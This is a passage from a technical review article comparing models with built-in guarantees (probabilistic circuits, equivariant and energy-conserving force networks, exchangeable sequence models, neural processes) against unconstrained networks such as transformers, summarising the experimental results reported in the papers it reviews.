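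Circuits also need a simpler property called smoothness, which means that all inputs to a sum cover the same variables. Larger circuits stack these operations in many layers, so averages of products become inputs to further products. If every product is decomposable and every sum is smooth, one pass through the network can compute the probability of any combination of values for any subset of the variables.

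A circuit can represent dependence even though each product treats its inputs as independent. In the weather example, independence would make the chance of rain and strong wind 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, not 0.39. The dependence comes from averaging over the two types of weather. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) shows that a sum over h hidden states like these can represent at most log₂ h bits of dependence between the two sides. Two types of weather allow at most one bit, of which this example uses about 0.09. Each extra bit requires twice as many states.

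The main restriction is therefore size. Peharz points out that a large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but some distributions that a graphical model can represent compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. He thinks this doesn't settle how well circuits can do in practice, because they have kept improving. He argues that researchers neglect circuits partly because they assume that models with exact inference must perform worse.

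### Scaling up circuits

Some of the early gap was due to software. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, but circuits have irregular connections, and early programs kept reloading the same values from memory. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, which groups the connections into blocks that a graphics processor can handle as ordinary matrix multiplications. Hidden Markov models, once standard in speech recognition, are a simple kind of circuit. For one with 130 million connections, PyJuice took 2.9 seconds to pass over 60,000 training examples, while two earlier programs took 91.6 and 934.7 seconds.

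The extra speed improved results without any change to the models. Liu and colleagues trained an existing hidden Markov model with 4,096 states for longer and reduced its perplexity on short sentences from 9.78 to 8.81. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 9 is equivalent to guessing evenly among nine tokens. Doubling the number of states reduced it only to 8.65.

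The next obstacle was the computation required to add states. A hidden Markov model with h states needs about h² operations per token, because any state can follow any other. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, arranged the states in a square grid and replaced the full table of transitions with two steps, one along the columns and one along the rows. Every state can still reach every other, but each token needs only about 2h^1.5 operations. With 262,144 states, that is 256 times fewer. The result is still a circuit, so inference remains exact.

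With this method, Zhang and colleagues reported the best results for circuits at the time on several standard data sets. Lower numbers in the table are better. Image scores are in bits per color value, and the diffusion scores for text are upper bounds.

| Data | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Flow models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.80 to 1.88 | 1.47 to 1.61 |
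| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | – | 40.24 to 137.9 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 5.08 | 4.62 | 4.09 to 4.28 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.81 to 3.98 | 3.40 |

The circuit was competitive at predicting characters, but on the larger text data set its perplexity was almost five times that of the better diffusion model. It also did worse than every neural model on images. The circuit generated 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, while one of the diffusion models took 3.6 seconds. The table does not include an autoregressive transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the models it compares had unequal training budgets. It therefore shows roughly how large the gap in accuracy is, but not how much of that gap exact inference causes.

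More recent work suggests that the restrictions on circuits are only part of the problem, because trained circuits also learn less than they could represent. Shao and Liu trained circuits on small images and repeatedly doubled the number of hidden states. Going from 16 to 32 states improved the average log-likelihood by 97 nats per image, but going from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. They then measured how much dependence the circuits had learned between different parts of an image. A circuit with 2,048 states can represent at most 11 bits of this dependence, and they estimate that the images contain at least 8.37 bits on average, but the circuits had learned only 3.62 bits.

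These circuits could therefore have represented much more dependence than they learned, and the images contained more. Better training might close some of the gap without giving up exact inference, but the improvements so far are small. Shao and Liu gained between 9 and 12 nats per image, less than half a percent of the total, by choosing better starting values and a better arrangement of the variables.

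### The output bottleneck

Zhao and colleagues compared probabilistic circuits with transformers. Both models are coherent over strings of tokens, so the comparison measures how much performance a model loses by being able to compute any probability over those strings exactly, not how much it loses by being coherent. Neither model guarantees coherence over statements about the world.

The first difference is in how the models turn a text into a prediction. A hidden Markov model has a fixed distribution over the next token for each hidden state. It computes the probability of each state given the text so far, then averages the distributions, weighted by those probabilities. The average cannot give a token more probability than every state gives it, so a token can get more than half the probability only if at least one state gives it that much. Each state can do this for only one token. A model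 with 128 states can therefore give more than 50% to at most 128 different tokens, however much data it is trained on. The vocabulary in these experiments has 50,257 tokens, and in real text the next token is often nearly certain.

A transformer summarizes the text as a list of numbers, uses it to compute a score for every token, then applies a softmax. A list of only two numbers can be enough to make any token nearly certain. We can picture the summary and the tokens as arrows from the center of a circle, with each token pointing in its own direction. Tokens that point in nearly the same direction as the summary get higher scores, and lengthening the summary arrow increases the differences between scores. If the summary arrow points directly at one token and is long enough, the softmax gives that token almost all the probability.

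Zhao and colleagues built four models to isolate this difference, combining two ways of reading text with two ways of making predictions. The sizes are for the largest versions, which have either 128 hidden states or a 128-number summary.

| Model | Reads text with | Predicts with | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Hidden states | Averaging | 6.45 million |
| Logit-HMM | Hidden states | Softmax | 12.93 million |
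| Prob-Transformer | Attention | Averaging | 13.27 million |
| Transformer | Attention | Softmax | 13.27 million |

They tested the models on three data sets. In the first, the models predict the last letter of an English word from the letters before it, using summaries of only 4 to 10 numbers and a vocabulary of 54 symbols. The second is Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text from which they took 17,736 training sequences of 64 tokens. The third is a subset of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, with 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The paper plots the losses as curves without listing their values, so only their order is clear.

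On all three data sets, each softmax model had a lower loss than its averaging counterpart. On Penn Treebank, the Logit-HMM came close to the transformer. On WikiText, it beat both the hidden Markov model and the Prob-Transformer but did clearly worse than the transformer. The hidden Markov model has half as many parameters as the Logit-HMM, which may explain part of the difference. But the transformer and the Prob-Transformer are the same size and show the same pattern, so averaging itself does seem to hurt performance.

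The near-tie on Penn Treebank is weaker evidence that circuits can catch up. That training set has only about 1.1 million tokens, compared with 25.6 million for WikiText, and a flexible model often needs more data before its advantage appears. The transformers also had just two layers. The gap was wider on WikiText, and a larger transformer with more data might well have widened it further.

### Does the softmax version keep exact inference?

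Zhao and colleagues do not discuss whether the Logit-HMM can still compute exact marginal probabilities, but its construction suggests that it cannot do so efficiently. Suppose one token of a text is missing and could be either of two equally likely tokens. Hidden state 1 has probability 0.9 at the next position if the missing token is the first of these, and 0.3 if it is the second. Suppose also that state 1 always produces "yes" and state 2 always produces "no".

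A hidden Markov model can average the state probabilities first, which gives 0.6, and then predict "yes" with probability 0.6. Predicting separately for each possibility and then averaging gives the same result, because the prediction is an average. The model therefore never has to go through the missing tokens one by one.

A softmax breaks this equality. The Logit-HMM takes the logarithms of the state probabilities, multiplies them by learned weights to get scores, and applies a softmax. If the weights are 2 for the matching state and 0 for the other, the probability of "yes" is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability of state 1. With p = 0.9 this gives 0.99, and with p = 0.3 it gives 0.16, so the correct average is about 0.57, but averaging the state probabilities first would give 0.69.

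To compute an exact answer when tokens are missing, the Logit-HMM must consider every possible way to fill the gaps. As with any language model, that means 50,257 cases for one missing token and about 2.5 billion for two. It remains coherent over strings because it still uses a softmax and the chain rule. But it no longer has the efficient exact inference that distinguishes a circuit from a transformer, so its lower loss does not show that a model with this property can match a transformer. Attention also prevents efficient exact inference in the Prob-Transformer, whose predictions are still as inflexible as a circuit's.

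### Fixed routing

The second difference is in how the models combine information from different parts of a text. Attention lets a transformer use different earlier tokens depending on the text. Most large circuits are instead structured-decomposable, meaning they follow a fixed tree that determines which groups of variables combine at each stage. For example, a tree might join neighboring tokens into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, in the same way for every text.

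Zhao and colleagues use separation rank to measure how well a model can connect two groups of variables. The separation rank is the smallest number R for which the model's function can take the form g₁(x)h₁(y) + … + g_R(x)h_R(y), where x is the first group and y is the second. A rank of 1 means that the groups are independent, and higher ranks allow more complicated relationships. The weather circuit has rank 2 between rain and wind, because it adds two products and no single product would give the same probabilities.

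Their first theorem is that, for any fixed tree, the variables can be divided so that the circuit's separation rank across the division is comparable to a transformer's. Ignoring smaller factors, the logarithm of the rank is of order T log d for a circuit of width d over T tokens, and d log d for a transformer of width d. However, the proof in the appendix gives only an upper limit on the circuit's rank and doesn't show that circuits reach it. The experiments are better evidence for the claim.

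These experiments used two data sets of artificial text made from random tokens. In one, each token appears twice in a row. In the other, the second half of the text repeats the first. The researchers trained circuits with two trees, one that first joins neighboring tokens and one that first joins each token in the first half to its copy in the second. The table gives the loss per token. A loss of 3.0 equals that of guessing evenly among about 20 tokens, and a loss of 6.3 equals that of guessing evenly among about 540.

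| Data | Tree joins neighbors | Tree joins the halves | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies next to each other | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Copies half a text apart | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

A circuit whose tree matched the data came close to the transformer, while one with the wrong tree did very badly. Real language has both short-range and long-range connections that differ from sentence to sentence, so no single tree is likely to fit all of it.

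It is less clear how much this matters for real text. Zhao and colleagues also restricted transformers to fixed trees, which isolates the effect of routing from the other features of a circuit. On Penn Treebank, the loss rose from 3.818 to 3.827 with one tree and to 3.871 with the other, which raises perplexity by about 1% and 5%. They call fixed routing a fundamental bottleneck, but these small increases suggest that it explains little of the gap on this data set. It might matter more for longer texts or larger models, which they did not test.

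A circuit can also combine several trees. For example, a final sum can average one circuit that joins neighbors and another that joins the two halves. The result still gives exact marginals, because the sum averages the exact marginals from each circuit. Zhao and colleagues prove that such combinations can compactly represent some distributions that no single-tree circuit can represent compactly.

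Combining trees helped mainly on artificial data. On a mixture of the two kinds of copying, it reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431. On a set of short sentences called UD-ATIS, the loss fell from 6.975 to 6.755, and on Penn Treebank, the larger of the two real data sets, it stayed at 6.527. These circuits were tiny, with four or eight values at each point in the tree, so larger ones might benefit more. But the results so far point to a trade-off, because switching to a softmax clearly reduced errors on real text but gave up exact inference, while combining trees preserved exact inference but did little to reduce errors on Penn Treebank.

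### Circuits that steer language models

A circuit can be useful without predicting text as well as a transformer. Suppose a user wants a sentence that contains the word "umbrella". A transformer can estimate the probability of each next token, but it cannot efficiently compute how likely each token is to lead to a sentence containing "umbrella", because it would have to sum over all possible endings. A hidden Markov model can compute this probability exactly for its own distribution.

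*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) describes two systems that use this idea, GeLaTo and its successor Ctrl-G. Developers first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. At each step, the system multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by the hidden Markov model's probability that the finished text will meet the constraint if that token is chosen. It then rescales the products to sum to one.

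For example, suppose that after "she picked up", the language model gives "the" probability 0.8 and "an" probability 0.2. The hidden Markov model estimates that "umbrella" will appear later with probability 0.1 after "the" and 0.6 after "an". The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the system chooses "the" with probability 0.4 and "an" with probability 0.6.

This method can guarantee that the finished text meets the constraint. If no ending could satisfy the constraint after a given token, the hidden Markov model gives that token a success probability of exactly zero, and the system never chooses it. As long as success is possible at one step, at least one next token keeps it possible, because the chance of success before choosing a token is an average of the chances afterward. The language model never rules out that token, because a softmax gives every token some probability. The guarantee assumes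 a fixed maximum length, no serious rounding errors and a sampler that does not discard unlikely tokens. An ordinary neural network trained to predict success could not provide this guarantee, since it might give a success probability of 0.01 to a token that makes success impossible.

The method does not guarantee that its text has the same distribution as the language model's own texts that meet the constraint, because the hidden Markov model only approximates the language model's probabilities. GeLaTo worked with language models of about 0.1 billion parameters. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* questions whether the approximation would still hold for models more than 100 times larger, such as Llama 2. A poor approximation can make sentences awkward or untypical, but they will still meet the constraint.

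*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying many solutions to a problem. The researchers choose a pattern of reasoning for each attempt and use the hidden Markov model to steer the language model to follow it. They train the hidden Markov model to imitate the initial language model. As training changes the language model, the imitation may become less accurate, but the attempts will still follow the required pattern.

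All these constraints apply to strings, so they do little to make a chatbot's opinions coherent. A constraint could require two percentages in the same answer to add up to 100, because a simple program can store the first number and check the second against it. But the constraint could not reconcile answers from separate conversations.

Circuits are nevertheless used alongside language models in hybrid systems. Shao and Liu list several applications from 2023 to 2026, including constrained generation, models that fill in many tokens at once, and speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. In these systems the transformer supplies most of the knowledge of language, and the circuit does a calculation that the transformer cannot do exactly.

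## Experiments on symmetry and energy conservation in physics models

Physics offers a fairer test of built-in guarantees than speech recognition or language modeling. Some neural networks that predict motion or forces obey a physical law exactly, whatever their parameters, while others learn it from examples. Several research groups have trained both kinds on the same data, and some have also matched the amount of computation. The experiments measure whether an exact guarantee makes a network less accurate and whether an unconstrained network catches up when scaled up, although the guarantees concern physical laws rather than the axioms of probability.

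One such law is that physics works the same way in every direction. A network is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Suppose the force on a hydrogen atom in a water molecule points east. If someone rotates the molecule 90 degrees counterclockwise, the force should point north with the same strength. An equivariant network always gives this result. An unconstrained network might predict a force that is 3% weaker or points slightly away from north. The usual remedy is data augmentation, or training on randomly rotated copies of each example. This reduces the errors but does not guarantee that the network's predictions will rotate correctly for a new molecule.

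### Colliding objects

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two transformers at predicting how solid objects fall and collide. A physics simulator produced 400,000 scenes with three to ten objects each. Given the objects at two moments, each model predicts their positions a moment later. One model is a standard transformer. The other represents points, directions and rotations as 16-number quantities, and combines them only in ways that ensure that rotating, reflecting or shifting the input does the same to the output. Both models move each object as a rigid whole, so even the standard transformer has some physics built in.

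The researchers trained models of several sizes with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, using enough data that they hardly needed to repeat any. These were small models. According to the fitted formulas, the best sizes for these budgets range from about 250,000 to 1.9 million parameters for the standard transformer, and from about 4,000 to 400,000 for the equivariant one. With C as the number of operations, the lowest achievable errors were:

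- Standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The standard transformer's error was about twice the equivariant model's at every budget. The formulas give a ratio of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest, so the equivariant model's advantage might be shrinking. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the two models would have equal error at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the results are also consistent with a constant advantage.

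A factor of two is a large advantage here, because the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, these budgets are measured in operations rather than training time. The equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, and training times for models with the same operation count differed by up to a factor of ten. Most of the advantage could therefore disappear in practice unless engineers write faster software for equivariant models.

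Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. With little data, the equivariant model was far more accurate than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. Training the standard transformer on rotated copies for thousands of passes made it as accurate as the equivariant model. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation can replace missing examples, but the network still needs computation to learn from them.

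### Forces on atoms

Exact quantum calculations are too slow for long simulations, so chemists use networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials to approximate the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. *Scaling laws and symmetry, evidence from neural force fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that equivariance became more valuable with scale. Each design's error fell as a power of the computation used, and a larger exponent means a faster fall.

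| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Equivariant, using distances and angles | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | Equivariant, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | about 6 times |

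Every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the ratio of the plain network's error to eSEN's by about 1.8. The exponents also rose in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, so the result does not depend on counting operations.

The guarantee probably explains only part of this. EGNN is exactly equivariant, yet its exponent is only slightly higher than the plain network's. Most of the improvement comes from differences among equivariant designs. Raising the level of geometric detail within eSEN also increased its exponent, although every version had the same guarantee. GemNet-OC also differs in combining information from four atoms in each message. The steep curves may therefore be due more to rich geometric features than to exact equivariance, although equivariant designs make those features convenient to use.

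Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to teach the plain network symmetry by adding a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. This required six times as much computation and did not change the network's exponent. They also trained the plain network on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, it eventually overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. With augmentation, it returned to an exponent of about 0.14, as if it had received fresh data, but it still fell further behind eSEN as computation grew.

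### Unconstrained models that match equivariant ones

A different unconstrained design, PET, has performed much better. It uses a transformer to process each atom's surroundings and has no built-in rotation symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of PET with up to 730 million parameters.

On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.925 for eSEN. On a test of heat conduction, PET's error was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for the next-best network. PET's predictions in these tests were averages over a set of rotations, which mainly improved the shapes of the predicted structures. On SPICE, a collection of small molecules and protein fragments, a version of PET with 190 million parameters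 had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five.

PET trained for three times as many passes over the SPICE data as eSEN did. Each pass takes less computation for PET, and the researchers estimate that the two models needed about the same amount overall, but they did not have eSEN's training times. Comparing PET with eSEN therefore gives weaker evidence about performance at equal compute than a scaling experiment would. It still suggests that the plain network's exponent of 0.142 is not typical of unconstrained models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left ordinary transformers out of their own comparison because training became unstable at larger sizes.

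Changing the training objective can also help. In *Learning inter-atomic potentials without explicit equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer together with a small second network that predicts how the transformer's internal representation of a molecule should change when the molecule rotates. Training penalizes any mismatch. After five passes over a million molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per angstrom), compared with 600 for the same transformer with augmentation. With longer training on four million molecules, the method became comparable to equivariant networks. Its advantage over augmentation in energy accuracy had mostly disappeared by four million molecules, but some advantage in force accuracy remained.

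Rotation symmetry may be unusually easy to learn. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of an example a network would need to learn each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 angstroms, about a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. Mirror symmetry would take two copies. Rotation would take about 20,000, which is feasible with a large data set that already contains similar structures in many orientations. Learning that the order of 30 neighboring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 2.7 × 10³², so nearly all modern networks build that symmetry in.

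For energy conservation, they know of no simple way to create such copies. Rotating a molecule gives a new example whose correct answer follows from the original one. Energy conservation instead limits how the predicted forces can change as the atoms move, so checking it requires comparing many predictions with each other.

### Work around a closed loop

A force is conservative if it comes from a potential energy. Each arrangement of the atoms has an energy, and the forces push the atoms toward arrangements with less. Such forces do no net work around a closed loop. For example, gravity does no net work on hikers who return to where they started, because they have gone down exactly as far as they went up. Conversely, if a force does no net work around any closed loop, the work needed to get from one point to another is the same by every route, so we can choose a starting point and define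 the energy of every other point as the work needed to reach it.

The force (−y, x) on a flat surface has no such energy. It pushes counterclockwise around the center. On a circle of radius 1, its strength is 1 and it points along the circle, so in each counterclockwise lap it does work on a particle equal to the circumference, 2π or about 6.28. After five laps, the particle is back where it began but has received about 31.4 units of energy. No energy function could account for this, because it would have to give the same point a different energy after each lap.

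None of these physics papers discusses preferences, but cyclic preferences fail in the same way. Let w(A, B) be the most an agent would pay to swap A for B. If the payments reflect a utility function u, measured in dollars, then w(A, B) = u(B) − u(A), and the payments around a cycle cancel:

[u(B) − u(A)] + [u(C) − u(B)] + [u(A) − u(C)] = 0

Gustafsson's job candidate would pay at least 20 dollars for each of three swaps, or at least 60 dollars around the cycle. If a utility function determined the payments, they would sum to zero, so no utility function can produce them, just as no potential energy can produce the force (−y, x).

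A conservative network outputs a single energy and calculates the forces from how that energy changes as each atom moves. These forces do no net work around a closed loop, whatever the network's parameters. For the same reason, a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot have cyclic preferences.

The physical case is much simpler in other respects. The true forces are conservative, so the constraint never excludes the right answer, and one short piece of calculus enforces it for every molecule. Coherence over open-ended statements is harder to specify and to enforce. Good results from conservative networks therefore show that a guarantee can work well when the rule is true, exact and easy to enforce, but they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to guarantee coherence over everything a user might ask.

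A money pump also needs a trader who chooses which swaps to offer, whereas errors in energy conservation can accumulate in a simulation of atoms without anyone choosing the path.

### When test error misses the problem

Networks that predict forces directly run two to three times faster than networks that calculate them from an energy. The direct networks aren't guaranteed to conserve energy, but training on conservative forces makes them approximately conservative. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) tested whether this was good enough for simulations of liquid water. They trained conservative and direct versions of PET and used each to simulate an isolated sample, whose temperature should fluctuate around a constant value.

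The water did not heat up with the conservative version, but with the direct version it heated up at about 7 trillion degrees per second. These simulations cover very short times, but at that rate the temperature would still rise by 700 degrees in a ten-billionth of a second. Orb, a general-purpose direct network not trained specifically on this water data, heated the sample about ten times faster.

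This heating came from a small violation of energy conservation. If forces are conservative, a small movement of one atom changes the force on a second atom exactly as much as moving the second changes the force on the first, for matching directions. Bigi and colleagues compared these responses and found that the part that broke this rule was only 0.4% as large as the total response. But a simulation uses the forces at every step, so even a small bias can keep adding energy.

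Thermostats, which adjust the speeds of simulated atoms to hold the temperature steady, did not fully solve the problem. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately restored the temperature but made molecules move through the water about five times more slowly. A gentler one that adjusted all the atoms together brought the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold.

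The direct version's force errors were also about 30% higher, so this experiment alone does not show that test error is misleading. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026) provide a better example in *How simple can you go?*. They trained a nearly standard transformer, with neither rotation symmetry nor energy conservation built in, on about 30 million molecular structures. Its average force error was 29.9 meV/Å, compared with 32.1 and 42.5 for two equivariant networks. In simulations it nearly conserved energy for a range of small structures, but the energy diverged for larger ones.

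The 2026 paper by Bigi and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it includes conservative and direct versions of PET trained on the same materials dataset, MPtrj. The table gives their average errors. The shear and bulk moduli measure how strongly a material resists changes in shape and volume, respectively.

| Measure | Conservative PET | Direct PET |
|---|---|---|
| Forces, MPtrj materials (meV/Å) | 9.1 | 7.8 |
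| Forces, Alexandria materials (meV/Å) | 51.7 | 47.7 |
| Forces, MAD structures (meV/Å) | 101.3 | 102.2 |
| Shear modulus (gigapascals) | 12.1 | 41.9 |
| Bulk modulus (gigapascals) | 17.0 | 20.5 |

The direct version runs faster, and its force errors are slightly lower on two of these data sets and almost equal on the third. But its error for the shear modulus is more than three times as large. To calculate a modulus, a program first moves the atoms repeatedly until the forces on them nearly vanish, and directly predicted forces can push them to the wrong arrangement. The researchers attribute the poor results to the lack of energy conservation, though the missing rotation symmetry may also contribute, since they did not average these predictions over rotations.

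With the larger PET network, the version that predicts forces directly was about as good as the conservative one at identifying stable materials, and better at predicting the energies of distorted molecules. It did worse on the heat conduction test, which depends on how forces change when atoms move slightly, with an error of 0.197 compared with 0.119 for the conservative version. How much the loss of energy conservation matters therefore depends on how a program uses the predictions, and a buyer cannot tell this from the average force error.

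Bigi and colleagues give two reasons why that average can mislead. Fast vibrations between bonded atoms produce the largest forces, so they dominate the average, while the slow collective movements that often interest chemists contribute little. Violations of energy conservation are also largest, relative to the true response, between distant atoms, and these pairs matter most for slow collective movements. A test set also scores each snapshot separately, so it cannot measure whether errors cancel or accumulate from one step to the next.

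### Combining direct and conservative forces

In the same water experiments, Bigi and colleagues recovered most of the speed of direct forces without the heating. They trained one network to predict both kinds of force, ran the simulation with the direct forces, and corrected them with conservative forces every eighth step. The simulation was about 20% slower than with direct forces alone, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

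Training can also combine the two approaches. A network first learns to predict forces directly, which takes less compute, and then switches to conservative forces, which are calculated from its predicted energy. The largest PET network made ten passes over its main data set with direct forces, then five with conservative ones. The finished network is guaranteed to conserve energy exactly, even though most of those passes trained it without that guarantee.

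## Experiments on built-in consistency in probability and preference models

Energy conservation resembles coherence, but it constrains forces rather than beliefs or preferences. Other experiments build in a form of coherence or measure what a network gains by giving it up. They cover predictions that should not depend on the order of the evidence, predictions for different columns of one table, rankings of options, and forecasts that must sum correctly. Most use small or specialized networks, and few compare models as closely matched as those in the best physics experiments.

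### Evidence in any order

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability depends on what was observed but not on the order. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times without knowing how it is weighted. Heads, heads, tails should be as probable as heads, tails, heads, because the order gives no information about the weighting. De Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of every length, the predictions match those of someone who starts with probabilities for each possible weighting and updates them after every toss. A network with exchangeable predictions would therefore do Bayesian inference about the weighting without representing it explicitly.

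Consistent predictions about several coin tosses are useful for making decisions. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin with one that always lands on the same side, where heads and tails are equally likely to be that side. Both coins have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. A player who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, then switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Working this out requires predictions about more than one toss, because the coins have the same chance of heads on the next one. When Mittal and colleagues used transformers to choose between two slot machines, simulating many future payouts rather than one reduced the winnings lost through bad choices by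 up to 60%.

Earlier researchers had tried to make transformers exchangeable by changing the attention mask, which determines which inputs can influence each other. A standard causal mask lets each observation influence only later ones, so their order can affect the prediction. The alternative lets all past observations influence each other and removes information about their order, so shuffling them cannot change the next prediction.

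Mittal and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee exchangeability. In a version of their example, a model gives heads a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two tosses, then gives tails on the third toss a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two results never changes the third prediction. But the model gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, and heads, tails, heads a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/9.

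They then trained two small transformers, identical except for their masks, on noisy points from random smooth curves. The two were about equally accurate on sequences up to the training length, but the causal transformer was about 10% better on longer ones. It also learned up to 20% more efficiently and took less computation to run, because it can store its computations for earlier observations. With the other mask, each new observation changes how the network processes all the others, so doubling the length of a sequence multiplies the computation by about eight instead of four.

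This counts against that mask more than against exchangeability, since the mask enforced only part of the property. Exchangeability is also an assumption about the data, and it can be false. If a coin wears down as people toss it, the order of the results carries information, and a model that uses the order is still coherent because the chain rule gives it one distribution over ordered sequences. Order dependence becomes incoherent when the order reflects only how a user happens to ask the questions.

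### Predicting several things at once

That problem arises with neural processes, networks trained on many small data sets to predict the rest of a new one from a few measurements. The simplest kind, the conditional neural process, predicts each missing value separately. Asking for more predictions never changes the others, so for a fixed set of measurements they are consistent by construction. But the network also treats the missing values as independent. If it gives a 10% chance of low wind at a wind farm and a 10% chance of heavy cloud at a solar farm, it gives a 1% chance of both, even if the same weather system usually causes both.

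*Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues, 2023) kept the trained networks and changed how they were used. The network predicts one value, draws a sample from that prediction, adds it to the measurements as if it were real, and then predicts the next value. This captures the dependence between wind and cloud, but the answer now depends on which is predicted first. Predicting wind first might give a 6% chance of both events, and predicting cloud first might give 8%.

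The table compares this method with three that stay consistent for a fixed set of measurements. Scores are average log-likelihoods per predicted value, so higher is better. A gain of 0.69 means a method assigns twice the probability density to the true values.

| Method | Consistent? | Artificial sawtooth curves | Brain recordings, filling gaps | Brain recordings, rebuilding part of a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
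| Separate predictions | Yes | 2.38 | −1.02 | −2.07 |
| Same network, one value at a time | No | 3.60 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
| One joint Gaussian | Yes | 2.16 | −0.35 | −0.57 |
| Hidden variable, better of two training methods | Yes | 3.51 | −1.04 | −1.53 |

Giving up consistency produced large gains over separate predictions. However, the joint Gaussian, a many-dimensional bell curve that can represent dependence, did about as well on the brain recordings. It failed on the sawtooth curves, whose sudden drops are not Gaussian. The hidden-variable model avoids that assumption and nearly matched the best score on the sawtooth, but its training relies on approximations and it did poorly on the recordings. In these experiments, the loss from guaranteeing consistency varied with what each design assumed or approximated to obtain it.

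Both approaches had practical drawbacks. The joint Gaussian model took much longer to train and works only when the inputs are one-dimensional, such as points in time. Predicting one value at a time requires a separate pass through the network for each value, which takes a lot of computation for large sets.

Later work on transformers reduced that computation. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that processes the real measurements once, ignoring their order, and keeps the predicted values in a separate ordered list. This made joint predictions up to 20 times faster with similar accuracy. In tests of forecasting brain recordings, where higher scores are better, a standard transformer scored −0.74 when it predicted values separately, 0.85 when it predicted them one after another in chronological order,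 and 1.07 when it predicted them one after another and the results were averaged over 128 random orders. Averaging removes much of the dependence on order, so here the more consistent answer was also more accurate, although some of the gain may come from random orders being easier to predict in.

Even separate predictions are consistent only until new evidence arrives. A coherent forecaster would then condition its joint distribution on the new measurement, but a conditional neural process recomputes its summary of the data and makes new predictions from it. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) explains that another design, the neural diffusion process, does condition correctly, but asking it about extra values can change its other answers.

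Robin Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, proves a limit on the size of the first problem. These networks average the information from n measurements, so one more measurement can move the average by only about 1/n, and the gap between the predictions before and after it shrinks as 1/n². With Young's illustrative constants, the gap is at most 0.02 nats with nine measurements and 0.0002 with 100. A perfectly coherent forecaster's predictions would also move when a measurement arrives, and Young acknowledges that a network with no gap would be ignoring new evidence. The figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on incoherence than as an estimate of it.

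### TabPFN and Bayesian prediction

TabPFN applies similar training to ordinary tables, such as a bank's records of loans and defaults. Its developers generate millions of artificial tables from randomly chosen processes, hide some of the answers, and train a transformer to predict them. The user then supplies a real table and a new row with an entry missing, and the network predicts that entry in one pass, without further training. This is amortized inference, and the random processes serve as the Bayesian prior.

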